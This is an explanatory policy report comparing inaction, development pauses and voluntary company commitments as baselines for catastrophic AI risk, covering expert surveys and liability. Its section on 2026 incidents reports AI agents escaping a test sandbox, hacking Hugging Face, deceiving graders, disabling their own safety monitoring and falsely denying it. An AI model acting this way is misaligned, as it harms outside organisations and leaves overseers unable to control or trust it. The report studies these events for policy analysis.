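# Doing nothing, pausing, or relying on company commitments: three baseline policies for catastrophic AI risk compared

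## The three options and how they can be compared

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. In 2026 a few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, build most of them. These systems write software, carry out research and act on computer networks with little supervision. Many researchers, and some of the companies' executives, think more capable successors could cause a catastrophe. Catastrophic risk is the chance of mass death, a lasting breakdown of society, or an irreversible loss of human control over AI. Because the most capable systems keep changing, lawmakers who need a fixed test tend to use the amount of computation used to train a model. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in the US House of Representatives, covers only developers that use more than 10^26 operations (a one followed by 26 zeros) to train a model, according to Broadband Breakfast's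 *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

There are many proposals for reducing this risk. Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) lists several that US lawmakers were discussing in early December: federal safety standards, continuous independent evaluation, mandatory incident reporting, and a "kill switch" that would let a company stop its own systems. Any such proposal has to do better than three simpler options: adding no new measures, pausing development, or relying on companies' own safety commitments.

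### Why a comparison needs a baseline

The effect of a policy is the difference between the world with it and the world without it. Only one of those worlds happens, so an analyst has to estimate the other, which economists call the counterfactual. Comparing the years before and after a policy is a poor way to estimate it. If a government introduced audits in a year when models also became far more capable, serious incidents might rise even though the audits had prevented some.

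The UK government's *Green Book* (2026), which British departments must follow when they appraise major spending and regulation, requires them to keep "business as usual" in the final comparison as a benchmark, even where it fails to meet the objective. Business as usual "does not mean doing nothing", since people, firms and public bodies go on pursuing their own aims without the new policy. The guidance distinguishes "deadweight", the outcomes that would have happened anyway, from "additionality", the outcomes that the measure produces. If an AI company already tests its models for dangerous abilities because its customers insist on it, a law requiring such tests adds only whatever goes beyond them. The baseline must also be fair, because exaggerating the dangers of business as usual makes almost any intervention look attractive, and understating them has the opposite effect.

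In the United States, the corresponding guidance is Circular A-4, issued by the White House's Office of Management and Budget. *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4* records that the office rewrote it in 2023 and went back to the 2003 text in February 2025. The Mercatus Center, a research centre at George Mason University, highlights a passage warning agencies not to assume that technology would stand still without regulation. In car safety, for example, that assumption leads an agency to credit its rule with improvements that manufacturers would have made anyway. With frontier AI, holding today's systems fixed in the baseline can also lead an analyst to understate what a measure could prevent, because danger may grow with capability.

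The choice to do nothing often goes unexamined. In *Catastrophic Risk Review*, the legal scholar Livermore (2022) points out that the White House weighs the costs and benefits of a US regulation only after an agency proposes it. Nobody has to do the same analysis for a rule that no agency proposed. For catastrophic risks, Livermore argues, failing to act is much more likely to cause trouble than an imprudent rule is, so the decision that matters most is scrutinized least. This is a good reason to treat doing nothing as an option with its own costs and benefits.

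### What each option includes

Doing nothing means adding no new measure aimed at catastrophic AI risk. Existing law and markets still operate, so courts can award damages and regulators can use the powers they already have. In the summer of 2026, for example, Anthropic suspended two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for several weeks to comply with export controls (Fortune, 2026). *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) describes a similar course, called "Light-Touch", in which private companies go on developing AI and governments intervene little. Barnett and Scher both work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that favours a global halt. What counts as doing nothing also depends on the date. By September 2026, several US states had enacted frontier AI safety laws, whose sponsors issued *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors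 of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (New York State Assembly, 2026), so a baseline set in December 2026 includes those laws.

Under a pause, developers stop making the most capable AI systems more capable, either for a set time or until some condition is met. Companies can still sell the systems they already have. Pacing is milder and only slows the growth of capabilities. A permanent ban, such as the one Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed on superintelligence (AI that exceeds human intelligence), is not a pause because no date or condition would end it.

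Pauses differ greatly in who stops and for how long. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. It kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*. A single country could also stop on its own. MIRI's *Summary* of the Barnett and Scher report allows for a domestic pause as leverage towards a global one, but rates an international pause as probably safer and easier to achieve politically. Semafor reported that the AI Futures Project, a research group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, wants the United States and China to pause frontier research together for a time. The broadest version is Barnett and Scher's "Halt", a worldwide moratorium on both developing and deploying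 frontier systems until researchers have justified confidence that they can resume safely, which might take decades. OpenAI's two-week pause is weak evidence about any of the larger versions.

The effects of a pause also depend on how the freed compute is used, meaning the chips, data centres and electricity that train and run AI systems. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, the economist Gan (2026) distinguishes two kinds of pause. In the first, all compute serves customers, so safety research stops along with capability research. In the second, the freed compute goes into safety research. The two look alike from outside because neither produces a stronger model, but they result in different amounts of safety knowledge by the time development resumes.

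A voluntary framework is a company's published set of commitments, not required by law, on how it will assess and limit severe risks. A company may write one alone, or a government may broker a common text. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of six technology companies signed a government-brokered accord. According to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026), it lists four measures for each company: internal controls on what models can do and how they behave, an internal team that checks the controls, an independent external auditor, and a board committee that receives the reports and makes sure that the company fixes any problems. The accord contains no penalties and does not specify who will choose the auditors. Eastland reported for Bloomberg, in *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures*, that the accord has no legal weight, although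 Trump called it "morally binding".

The options overlap. A voluntary framework can include a pause: OpenAI had pledged in its own published policies to pause development if a model reached the "critical" level of danger, according to Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has already blown past its own internal red lines* (2026). Two companies can also draw opposite conclusions at the same time. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that OpenAI brought in new safety practices in August over its forthcoming Astra model, while Anthropic held that its own safeguards, if followed, made a pause on its most capable models unnecessary. A pause may also happen without a company commitment or government action. In the game-theoretic model of *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), the leading firm can race to a chosen distance beyond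 what safety research supports and then wait until either safety or its rival catches up. At intermediate levels of hazard, both this pattern and an all-out race are equilibria, meaning that neither firm gains by departing from whichever one they are in.

Overlap between the options also complicates the baseline. The leading companies already have frameworks, so if governments do nothing new in December 2026, company promises are still in place. To find what those promises contribute, an analyst has to ask how the same companies would behave without them, under pressure only from customers, insurers and courts.

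None of the three largest jurisdictions has adopted a pause. The United States relies mainly on voluntary action, through the September accord and a federal framework for testing frontier models. Officials finalised the framework in August but did not publish it (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, 2026). State laws also apply. Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026), and members of both parties back bills that would make company risk frameworks compulsory (Crowell & Moring, *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*, 2026). The bills have not become law, and the president prefers what he calls self-policing. The European Union's AI Act goes beyond all three options by placing legal duties on developers of general-purpose models. Companies published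 fuller safety frameworks as European and American compliance deadlines approached (Future of Life Institute, *AI Safety Index Summer 2026*, 2026). China takes part in safety talks with Washington, but in July it launched its own governance body with 29 founding members, which did not include the United States, Britain or the EU. Euronews' *As the West mulls slowing AI down, will China follow suit* (2026) presents this as an alternative to joining a Western-led slowdown.

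### Benefit, externality and practicality

An option's benefit is the probability of catastrophe if nobody adds a new measure, minus the probability under that option over the same period. Doing nothing therefore has zero benefit by definition, but the *Green Book* advises against setting business as usual to zero when presenting results. That advice suits this subject because someone who learns only that a measure cuts the risk by ten percentage points cannot tell whether 2 percent or 60 percent remains.

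Authors differ on what counts as a catastrophe. Gan counts only an irreversible loss of human control over AI. Barnett and Scher rate four dangers separately: loss of control, misuse by malicious people, war between great powers, and the lock-in of an authoritarian or otherwise harmful order. They judge that a Halt would reduce the first three risks to low, whereas Light-Touch would leave loss of control and misuse high and war medium. They rate lock-in medium under both. Barnett and Scher both advocate a Halt, and their ratings rest on argument, not measurement. Still, unlike a single probability, separate ratings show which dangers a policy would not reduce.

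Externality covers the costs and benefits of a decision that fall on people who took no part in it. Pollution is the textbook example of a harmful externality, and education of a beneficial one. Most of the people an AI catastrophe would kill have no say in how any company trains its models, so the risk is itself a very large externality. A careful comparison counts the size of that risk once, under benefit. Externality then covers who bears the risk and any other effects on outsiders, such as patients who would get a new treatment later because of a pause. National appraisal handles this badly because it looks mainly at effects within one country. The *Green Book* defines social value as value to residents of the United Kingdom, which suits a bypass much better than a technology whose failures could reach everyone. Different kinds of effects are also hard to add together. Gan reports the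 loss to AI customers and the probability of catastrophe side by side and declines to convert one into the other, so readers must decide how much loss of service they would accept for a given gain in safety.

Practicality is whether an option can be adopted, checked, enforced and kept up. The *Green Book* has a similar test, achievability, which requires sound arrangements to deliver, monitor and evaluate a proposal. Checking is often the hard part. According to Gan, a regulator enforcing a full pause must observe that no compute is used to train or improve models. To enforce a cap on monthly risk, it must observe the risk itself, which can't be measured directly. Doing nothing is easy to adopt, which Barnett and Scher list among its advantages. But they also call it untenable, because they expect governments to step in once AI matters enough to militaries and economies.

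Practicality also affects a policy's expected benefit. A measure that would cut the probability of catastrophe by 30 percentage points, with a 10 percent chance of holding, has an expected benefit of 3 points. So does a measure that would cut it by 5 points, with a 60 percent chance of holding. This calculation assumes that a failed attempt leaves the world no worse off, which is disputed for some policies.

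### From a monthly hazard to a probability

Some authors state the risk per month and others over a whole period, so comparing them requires a conversion. The hazard is the chance that the catastrophe happens in a given month if it has not happened already. If the hazard is 1 percent every month, the chance of avoiding catastrophe is 0.99 for one month and 0.99 to the twelfth power, or about 0.886, for twelve. The probability of catastrophe within the year is therefore about 11 percent, slightly less than 12 percent because an irreversible catastrophe can happen only once.

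Working in continuous time gives a neater rule. In each short interval the chance of having survived shrinks in proportion to the hazard, and a quantity that shrinks in proportion to itself decays exponentially. The monthly hazards add up to a cumulative hazard, H, and the probability of catastrophe, P, is

P = 1 − e^(−H)

where e is about 2.718. Twelve months at 0.01 give H = 0.12 and P = 1 − e^(−0.12), again about 11 percent. The formula also runs backwards, as H = −ln(1 − P). A probability of 75 percent corresponds to H = ln 4, or about 1.39. Gan takes that 75 percent from a worked example by the AI Futures Project. It is the group's judgment of the risk over an 18-month period of full-speed development, which begins with AI that fully automates software engineering and ends with AI that outdoes top human experts at virtually every cognitive task.

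Spread evenly over 18 months, a cumulative hazard of 1.39 is nearly 8 percent a month. But the hazard can be uneven. The calibration in *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), which also starts from 75 percent, puts three quarters of the hazard in the last three months, or roughly 0.35 a month. The formula needs only the total, whether the danger comes from running existing systems or from building stronger ones. Hazards also add across companies. The AI Futures Project has suggested, as an example, a cap of 1 percent a month for each frontier company. Five companies each running exactly at that cap for a year would produce H = 0.6, or a 45 percent chance of catastrophe.

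Because the curve flattens as the cumulative hazard H grows, the same reduction in H lowers the probability of catastrophe less when the world is already more dangerous. Reducing H by 0.12 lowers the probability from 11 percent to zero in a safer world, but only from 75 percent to about 72 percent in a more dangerous one. Even halving H in the more dangerous world leaves the probability at 50 percent.

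## How large the risk is if nothing new is done

Converting a monthly hazard into a probability is easy, but nobody can measure the hazard, so researchers have mostly asked experts for their judgment. The baseline is the chance of catastrophe if nobody adds a new measure, which is rarely what the experts estimate. A forecaster who puts the chance of extinction at 10 percent has usually allowed for governments and companies reacting to danger. If those reactions would lower the risk, the figure for doing nothing should be higher than 10 percent.

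### Surveys and forecasting panels

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has polled AI researchers since 2016. For its latest survey, it invited 19,874 people who had published at six leading venues in 2023, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). About 10 percent replied, and AI Impacts analysed 1,580 of the responses. The respondents answered in December 2024, but the results were not published until September 2026.

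*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts over three rounds in late 2025. It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read each other's reasons and may then revise their answers. The most recent large exercise, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, surveyed a standing panel of AI experts, superforecasters (people with unusually accurate forecasting records) and members of the public between 19 May and 10 June 2026.

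| Source | Outcome | Condition | Period | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Portfolio, on the AI Impacts survey | Human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | None | No deadline | Median 10%, mean 18.3% |
| Saeri and colleagues | More than 1 million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable harm, from dangerous AI capabilities | No additional AI-specific mitigation | Late 2025 to late 2030 | Mean 21.5% |
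| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | AI causes the death of more than 10% of people within five years | Slow AI progress to 2030 | By 2050 | Median 1% |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | Same | Rapid AI progress to 2030 | By 2050 | Median 5% |

Only the Delphi study directly examined a world without new measures. In its business-as-usual scenario, which is almost the same as doing nothing, organisations and governments keep their existing practices and add nothing specific to AI. The panel gave 18 of 24 kinds of risk at least a 10 percent chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years. Under "pragmatic mitigations", five of those 18 stayed above 10 percent, so the experts expected feasible measures to help but leave considerable risk. The 24 kinds of risk overlap, so adding their probabilities would count some catastrophes more than once.

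The study's threshold is low, however. A cyberattack that cost $100 billion would count, even though the world would recover from it. Risk estimates depend heavily on the definition. The Forecasting Research Institute's median expert gave a 62 percent chance that AI causes an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050, but only a 1 to 5 percent chance, depending on how fast AI progresses, that it kills a tenth of humanity by then. The stricter definition would exclude an AI takeover that killed fewer people than that.

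In the AI Impacts survey, the mean is well above the median because a minority gave very high answers. Across three versions of the question, 51 percent of respondents put the chance at 10 percent or more, and 26 percent put it at 25 percent or more. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reported the previous round, which surveyed 2,778 researchers and had a median of 5 percent. The median has since doubled, but the mean rose only from 16.2 to 18.3 percent, so the doubling probably exaggerates the change in opinion.

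Estimates also depend heavily on who answers. AI Impacts thinks it reached too few researchers at frontier companies, who now publish less at the venues it sampled. Those who speak publicly tend to give high figures. Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction from AI within a decade above 10 percent, according to the L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). In an interview series by the nonprofit Palisade Research, Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the chance of extinction at about half, according to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*. Palisade found its interviewees through its own contacts and acknowledges that they are not representative of the companies' staff. At a public event on AI and extinction at Harvard, the audience's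 median answer before the talk was about 50 percent, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), but people who attend such an event are likely to be worried already.

Language models can't settle how large the risk is, because their estimates probably repeat an average of published human opinion. In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) asked 241 models the AI Impacts question, and 18 percent of their explanations referred to surveys, experts or forecasters. The models' median answer was 10 percent. The middle 90 percent of their answers ran from 3.5 to 15.8 percent, compared with 0 to 70 percent among human researchers in 2023.

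### Full-speed takeoff and normal technology

The highest figure in common use is 75 percent, to which Gan and *Agreements Have a Clock* calibrate their models. It comes from a hypothetical example in AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* that illustrates how a regulator might set a risk limit. In the example, risk assessors put the chance of irreversible AI takeover at 75 percent if companies go through the 18-month period at full speed, which the group calls a full-speed takeoff. The numbers don't come from a survey or simulation. The group offers them "for the sake of example" and says it is "highly uncertain" about both the speed of takeoff and the difficulty of alignment.

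The 75 percent is also conditional on such a takeoff. Members of the group give median dates between 2027 and 2030 for its starting point, the full automation of software engineering. Someone who accepts the 75 percent but gives a full-speed takeoff only a 20 percent chance would put the risk from this route at 15 percent, close to the mean answer in the AI Impacts survey. Some of the disagreement is therefore about whether such a takeoff will happen, and the rest is about how dangerous it would be. In the Forecasting Research Institute's rapid scenario, AI matches or surpasses the best humans at both cognitive and physical tasks by 2030, but even then the median expert gives only a 10 percent chance by 2100 of an AI catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity. The 75 percent and 10 percent estimates are for different outcomes, but that probably doesn't explain the whole gap between them.

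People who regard AI as a normal technology are at the other end of the range. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor coined the phrase in a 2025 essay, *AI as Normal Technology*, which compares AI with electricity and the internet. With Rishi Bommasani, they restated their position in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026). They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, but argue that people and organisations will determine how fast AI changes the world. On this view, society has time to notice and correct failures. They take seriously the prospect of AI automating AI research, but do not assume this would lead to superintelligence.

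Narayanan and Kapoor consider probabilities of AI extinction too unreliable to guide policy, so the closest available estimates come from sceptical forecasters. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes an older project with 22 participants. The sceptics, mostly superforecasters, gave a 0.12 percent chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100, while the worried participants, all domain experts, gave 20 percent. The Forecasting Research Institute's slow scenario gives a 2 percent chance of a less severe outcome by the same date. But that scenario assumes AI that only assists human workers, so it does not test the claim that even very capable AI would take effect slowly.

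A low estimate of the risk does not necessarily justify doing nothing. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan urge institutional reform and call societal resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks. Their optimism depends partly on people taking such steps.

### Why the estimates differ so much

Forecasters have no base rate for AI catastrophes because none has happened. Engineers, by contrast, can estimate how often an aircraft part fails from records of millions of flight hours. A forecaster of AI risk has to choose an analogy (earlier technologies, wars, the arrival of a more capable species), and the choice largely determines the answer. The wording of a question also has more influence when there is no base rate. When AI Impacts asked when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than humans, researchers gave even odds of this happening by 2042. When it asked when every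 occupation could be automated, which describes a similar world, the date was 2098.

Experts also disagree about how an AI system would cause a catastrophe. Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* uses engineered disease as an example. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project can imagine a much smarter system tricking someone into making and releasing a deadly virus. Eric Xing, a machine-learning professor with a doctorate in microbiology, thinks such an attempt would probably fail because a mistake at any stage can ruin the process. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a former OpenAI safety engineer, objects that the predictions are too vague to prove or disprove.

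Such disagreements can lead to very different estimates. Suppose a route to catastrophe has five steps. The whole route has about a 3 percent chance of success if each step has a 50 percent chance, and about a 59 percent chance if each has a 90 percent chance. People who imagine an AI system somewhat better than today's tend towards the lower figure for each step. Those who imagine one far more capable than any human give all five steps higher chances, and add that the system can try another route if one fails.

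The speed of progress is another source of error. In the AI Impacts surveys, the year by which respondents gave machines a 50 percent chance of outperforming people at every task moved from 2061 in the 2016 round to 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in 2024. For *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed a panel in April and May 2026 on the longest software task that any model would complete 80 percent of the time by the end of the year, measured by how long a human expert would need. The median expert forecast 3.4 hours. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, the evaluation group METR published a result of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos.

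Forecasters have not always underestimated AI progress. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that the median forecast on benchmarks related to AI research was mostly accurate for 2025. Three quarters of these forecasters also put the chance that highly capable AI would lead to extremely bad outcomes above 10 percent. Their accuracy on benchmarks is only slight support for their views on catastrophe.

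The effect of underestimating AI progress on a risk estimate depends on how much more dangerous the forecaster thinks rapid progress is. For a panellist who accepts the Forecasting Research Institute's expert medians and treats its slow and rapid scenarios as the only possibilities, raising the chance of rapid progress from 25 to 75 percent would only double the 2050 risk, from 2 to 4 percent. Underestimating the pace would matter more to someone who thinks, like the AI Futures Project, that most of the danger lies in a short period of very rapid progress.

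All three large surveys closed before July 2026, when the year's most serious publicly known incident occurred. An October poll by the news site Cybernews came after the incident but covered only 103 researchers. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, 30 percent of them found it very plausible that self-improving AI would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, and 8 percent found it not at all plausible. Cybernews did not ask them for a probability of catastrophe.

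### AI agents' misbehaviour in 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack, with some of their usual safeguards reduced. The models ran as agents, which can take actions on computers by themselves. They escaped the isolated test environment and broke into parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI attributes the intrusion mainly to an unreleased research model. GPT-5.6 Sol, a model of similar scale, also took part.

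OpenAI invited the AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research to investigate. METR found that roughly 700 agents had attacked Hugging Face over six days, where early accounts had suggested one or two, as Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) reports. About 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. They were trying to do well on the hacking test, chiefly by learning how it was graded and deceiving the grader.

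Hugging Face and its customers bore the direct harm. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* (Dubach, 2026) reports that the agents reached five customer datasets that appeared related to test material, along with internal credentials, a database and some source code. Hugging Face found no unauthorised change in the software it shipped. Amodei writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that nobody was hurt and that the economic damage was minimal. He heads Anthropic, a competitor of OpenAI, and uses the incident to argue for slower development.

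OpenAI's investigation found that training may have reinforced some of the behaviour. In one training run, agents increasingly learned to probe and exploit their surroundings, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). But CyberScoop quotes OpenAI as concluding that the tendency to compromise infrastructure can fall more than 100-fold when a model runs with the software and instructions used for the public ChatGPT. OpenAI also later ran some of the agents' records through an automated review system, which flagged many of the dangerous actions.

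By 16 October, OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaviour by its AI agents, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). In June, one agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government learned of the breach only in September, as Information Age reports in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

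*OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (ABC News, 2026) describes two further cases that did little outward damage but bear more directly on loss of control. Agents treated routine instructions as permission to weaken OpenAI's safety monitoring, and one of them then falsely denied it. OpenAI said the behavior might be harmless over-persistence, but that it had no satisfying explanation.

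The 19 cases do not show how often such incidents happen. OpenAI runs a very large number of agents, and a company that investigates and discloses more will report more cases than an equally risky one that does not. Amodei writes that similar but less severe incidents have happened at other companies, including Anthropic.

Evidence about what the models can do is firmer. On 1 December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date*. The range, a simulated network for practising attacks, imitated a hardened company network, and the institute had not planted a way in. Both OpenAI models took it over without human help in every run they completed, and GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost was $168. GPT-5.6 Sol, the model from the Hugging Face incident, never succeeded. The institute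 had first seen a model beat its small, weakly defended network only in April.

The test was easier than a real attack in some respects. The institute had turned off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. Even so, the institute says the result supports OpenAI's decision to rate both models "Critical" for cyber risk.

### What follows from the incidents

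Some people conclude from these events that a catastrophe is near. Amodei makes the most careful version of this argument, which is that agents as misaligned as those in July, but more capable, could do catastrophic damage. He worries that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of such agents could take over the entire internet through a lasting botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and cause up to hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The December results support the claim about capability, since OpenAI's newer models can do what GPT-5.6 Sol could not, but they don't show that the newer models are equally likely to misbehave. The damage Amodei describes would count as catastrophic in the Delphi study, but it would not amount to an irreversible loss of control.

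How far the July incident should raise an estimate depends on how surprising it would have been in a safer world. Suppose that someone starts with a 10 percent chance of an eventual loss of control. Suppose too that an incident like this had a 90 percent chance of happening by now if AI is heading that way, and a 60 percent chance if it is not. The estimate should then rise to

0.10 × 0.90 / (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.90 × 0.60) ≈ 0.14

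or 14 percent. To reach 50 percent, the incident would have to be nine times as likely in the dangerous world as in the safe one. These inputs are only illustrative, but a moderate increase seems reasonable. Agents that cheat on tests are common enough to be expected in either world. Hundreds of agents cooperating for days against an outside company are more surprising, and so count for more.

The small damage is weaker evidence of a manageable risk than others take it to be. With a hazard of 5 percent every month, the chance of getting through a year without a catastrophe would still be about 54 percent. A year without one is therefore poor evidence against even a very high hazard, and even poorer evidence about systems that nobody had built at the time. The damage in July was also small partly because the agents were trying to pass a test, and much of what they took seems to have related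 to it. With the same access and a different aim, they might have done far more harm. Dubach points out that the absence of tampered software does not prove that the agents were unable to tamper with it.

OpenAI's 100-fold reduction is better evidence that the risk is manageable, because it is a reduction in how often the behaviour occurs. But it compares different operating conditions for a model, and companies will keep testing and training models under conditions unlike those of a public product. Greater use can also cancel out a 100-fold drop in the rate per task. If the number of tasks grows 100-fold, the expected number of incidents stays the same.

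Small failures can reduce the risk if people learn from them. Some of the Forecasting Research Institute's panellists gave low estimates because they expected warning events to lead to protective mandates before a catastrophe could kill a tenth of humanity. To learn from a failure, people have to find out about it in time. Australia heard about the Medicare breach about three months late, and the first accounts of the Hugging Face attack missed almost all of the agents involved. Someone also has to act, and a policy of doing nothing would bring no new mandates, so any correction would have to come from the companies themselves or from existing law and markets.

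## What restrains AI companies when no new measure is taken

Even without new rules, an AI company that causes harm can lose customers and insurance cover, and face lawsuits and action from existing regulators. Society also adapts by guarding against failures it has seen. These forces work best on harms that are common and small enough for a company to pay for. They work less well on catastrophes, which are rare and too large for a company to pay for.

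### Customers and reputation

Businesses that buy AI do not want it to leak their data or delete their files, so a developer can earn more by making its models dependable. Amodei has argued that Anthropic's commercial success follows from its aim of building safe AI, because companies want models that are easy to control and understand, according to Semafor's *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO* (2025). Asianet Newsable's *US FTC Escalates AI Safety Investigation, Demands Testimony From Anthropic Executives* reports that more than 1,900 customers each paid Anthropic at least $1 million over a year. Complaints from customers this large, or the fear of them, give a developer a reason to test a model for longer or fix a fault before release.

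This pressure mostly discourages harm to the customers themselves. Customers have less reason to leave over harm to outsiders, and they can't judge a model that the developer has not released. The July attack on Hugging Face came mainly from an unreleased model.

Developers also share part of their reputation. When Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public in October 2026, it warned investors that a serious incident at any frontier developer could bring a backlash and sweeping regulation on the whole industry, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. Because some of the blame for one company's accident falls on the others, however careful they are, each company has less to gain from caution than the industry as a whole.

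Sales figures from 2026 suggest that customers care more about how well a model works than about safety incidents. Anthropic's revenue grew 45 percent in the third quarter, to $16.8 billion, which the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, considers weak. He thinks Anthropic struggled relative to OpenAI, partly because users disliked several of Anthropic's models. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack that same quarter. The comparison isn't clean, because Anthropic also disclosed that its Claude model had attacked three organisations during testing, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*.

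Anthropic's filing contained 93 pages of risks, some of them existential, but investors still valued the company at about $2 trillion after its first day of trading in November, according to The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026). Investors have little financial reason to mark down shares for the chance of human extinction, since nobody would be left to profit from having avoided them.

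### Liability in court

A company that expects to pay for the harm it causes has a reason to adopt any safeguard that costs less than the damages the safeguard would avoid. LawAI, a research organisation that studies AI and law, considers liability especially promising for extreme risks. Lawmakers do not yet know which safeguards work best, and under liability companies have to find out for themselves. Liability also protects third parties, who have no contract with the company through which to demand precautions.

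Current US law weakens this incentive in two ways, according to *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*. Victims generally have to prove negligence, and courts face tight limits on punitive damages, which are sums beyond the victim's loss. Negligence is hard to prove when experts disagree about what careful training of a frontier model would involve. One remedy is strict liability, which makes a company pay whether or not it was careless. Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* argues that courts should apply it to frontier AI, as they do to keeping wild animals or blasting with dynamite. Judges could move in that direction without a new statute, so liability might become stronger even if legislators do nothing.

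A court can order a company to stop before harm occurs, as well as award damages afterward. Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division* reports that Florida asked a judge in September to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight, and that the judge had not ruled by mid-November. Eight other states want an order against self-improving models unless OpenAI can ensure that they are aligned with human values. On 12 November, a group of nonprofits sued five developers to block further development of their most advanced models. They allege that the companies knowingly built systems they cannot reliably control, according to CBS News' *Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers can't control their own tech*. If a judge agreed, existing law would produce something close to a pause. But the nonprofits rely on California's law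 against unfair business practices and on public nuisance, and halting a whole line of research on those grounds would be a large step for a judge.

### When the harm exceeds what the company owns

The threat of damages deters a company only up to the amount it can lose. Suppose a safeguard lowers the probability of some harm by Δp. If the harm would cost society H, the safeguard is worth Δp × H to society. But the owners of a company worth W cannot lose more than W, so when H is larger than W, the safeguard is worth at most Δp × W to them.

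A safeguard might cost $1 billion and cut the chance of a $10 trillion harm by 0.1 percentage point. Society gains 0.001 × $10 trillion, or $10 billion in expectation, which is ten times the cost. A company worth $500 billion can lose no more than that, so it gains only 0.001 × $500 billion, or $0.5 billion, and will not buy the safeguard if it considers only money.

The company would have to be worth $1 trillion to break even on this safeguard. At a value of about $2 trillion, Anthropic should buy it, because the expected benefit would be $2 billion and the cost $1 billion. But it would still refuse an equally effective safeguard that cost $5 billion. The calculation also assumes that the harm would certainly wipe out the company's value. If the chance of that were only 40 percent, perhaps because victims might fail to prove whose model was responsible, the expected benefit would fall to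 $0.8 billion and the company would refuse the original safeguard too.

Victims would collect much less than $2 trillion, because the share price would collapse along with the company's prospects. Anthropic had about $131 billion on hand when it filed, according to Mowshowitz, and its share sale raised about $79 billion more, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. The total is about 2 percent of the harm in the example. Noema points out that in a still worse case, there might be no working court, or nobody left to sue.

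The people who run AI companies also have non-financial reasons for caution. They would be among the victims of a global catastrophe, and some founded their companies because they feared one. But an executive's own life is a very small part of the total harm. An executive who believes a rival would build the same system anyway may also think that holding back would do little to protect them.

Larger punitive awards for smaller accidents could close some of the gap, because a company can still afford them. *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* also suggests compulsory liability insurance, which would add an insurer's money to the company's own.

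### Insurance

Insurers have to pay for the accidents they cover, so they want fewer of them. For boilers, buildings and cars, they inspect what they cover and charge more for greater risks, as AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) explains. Similarly, a few insurers now run simulations to see how often an AI system makes mistakes before they agree to cover it, which amounts to an informal audit, according to Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*.

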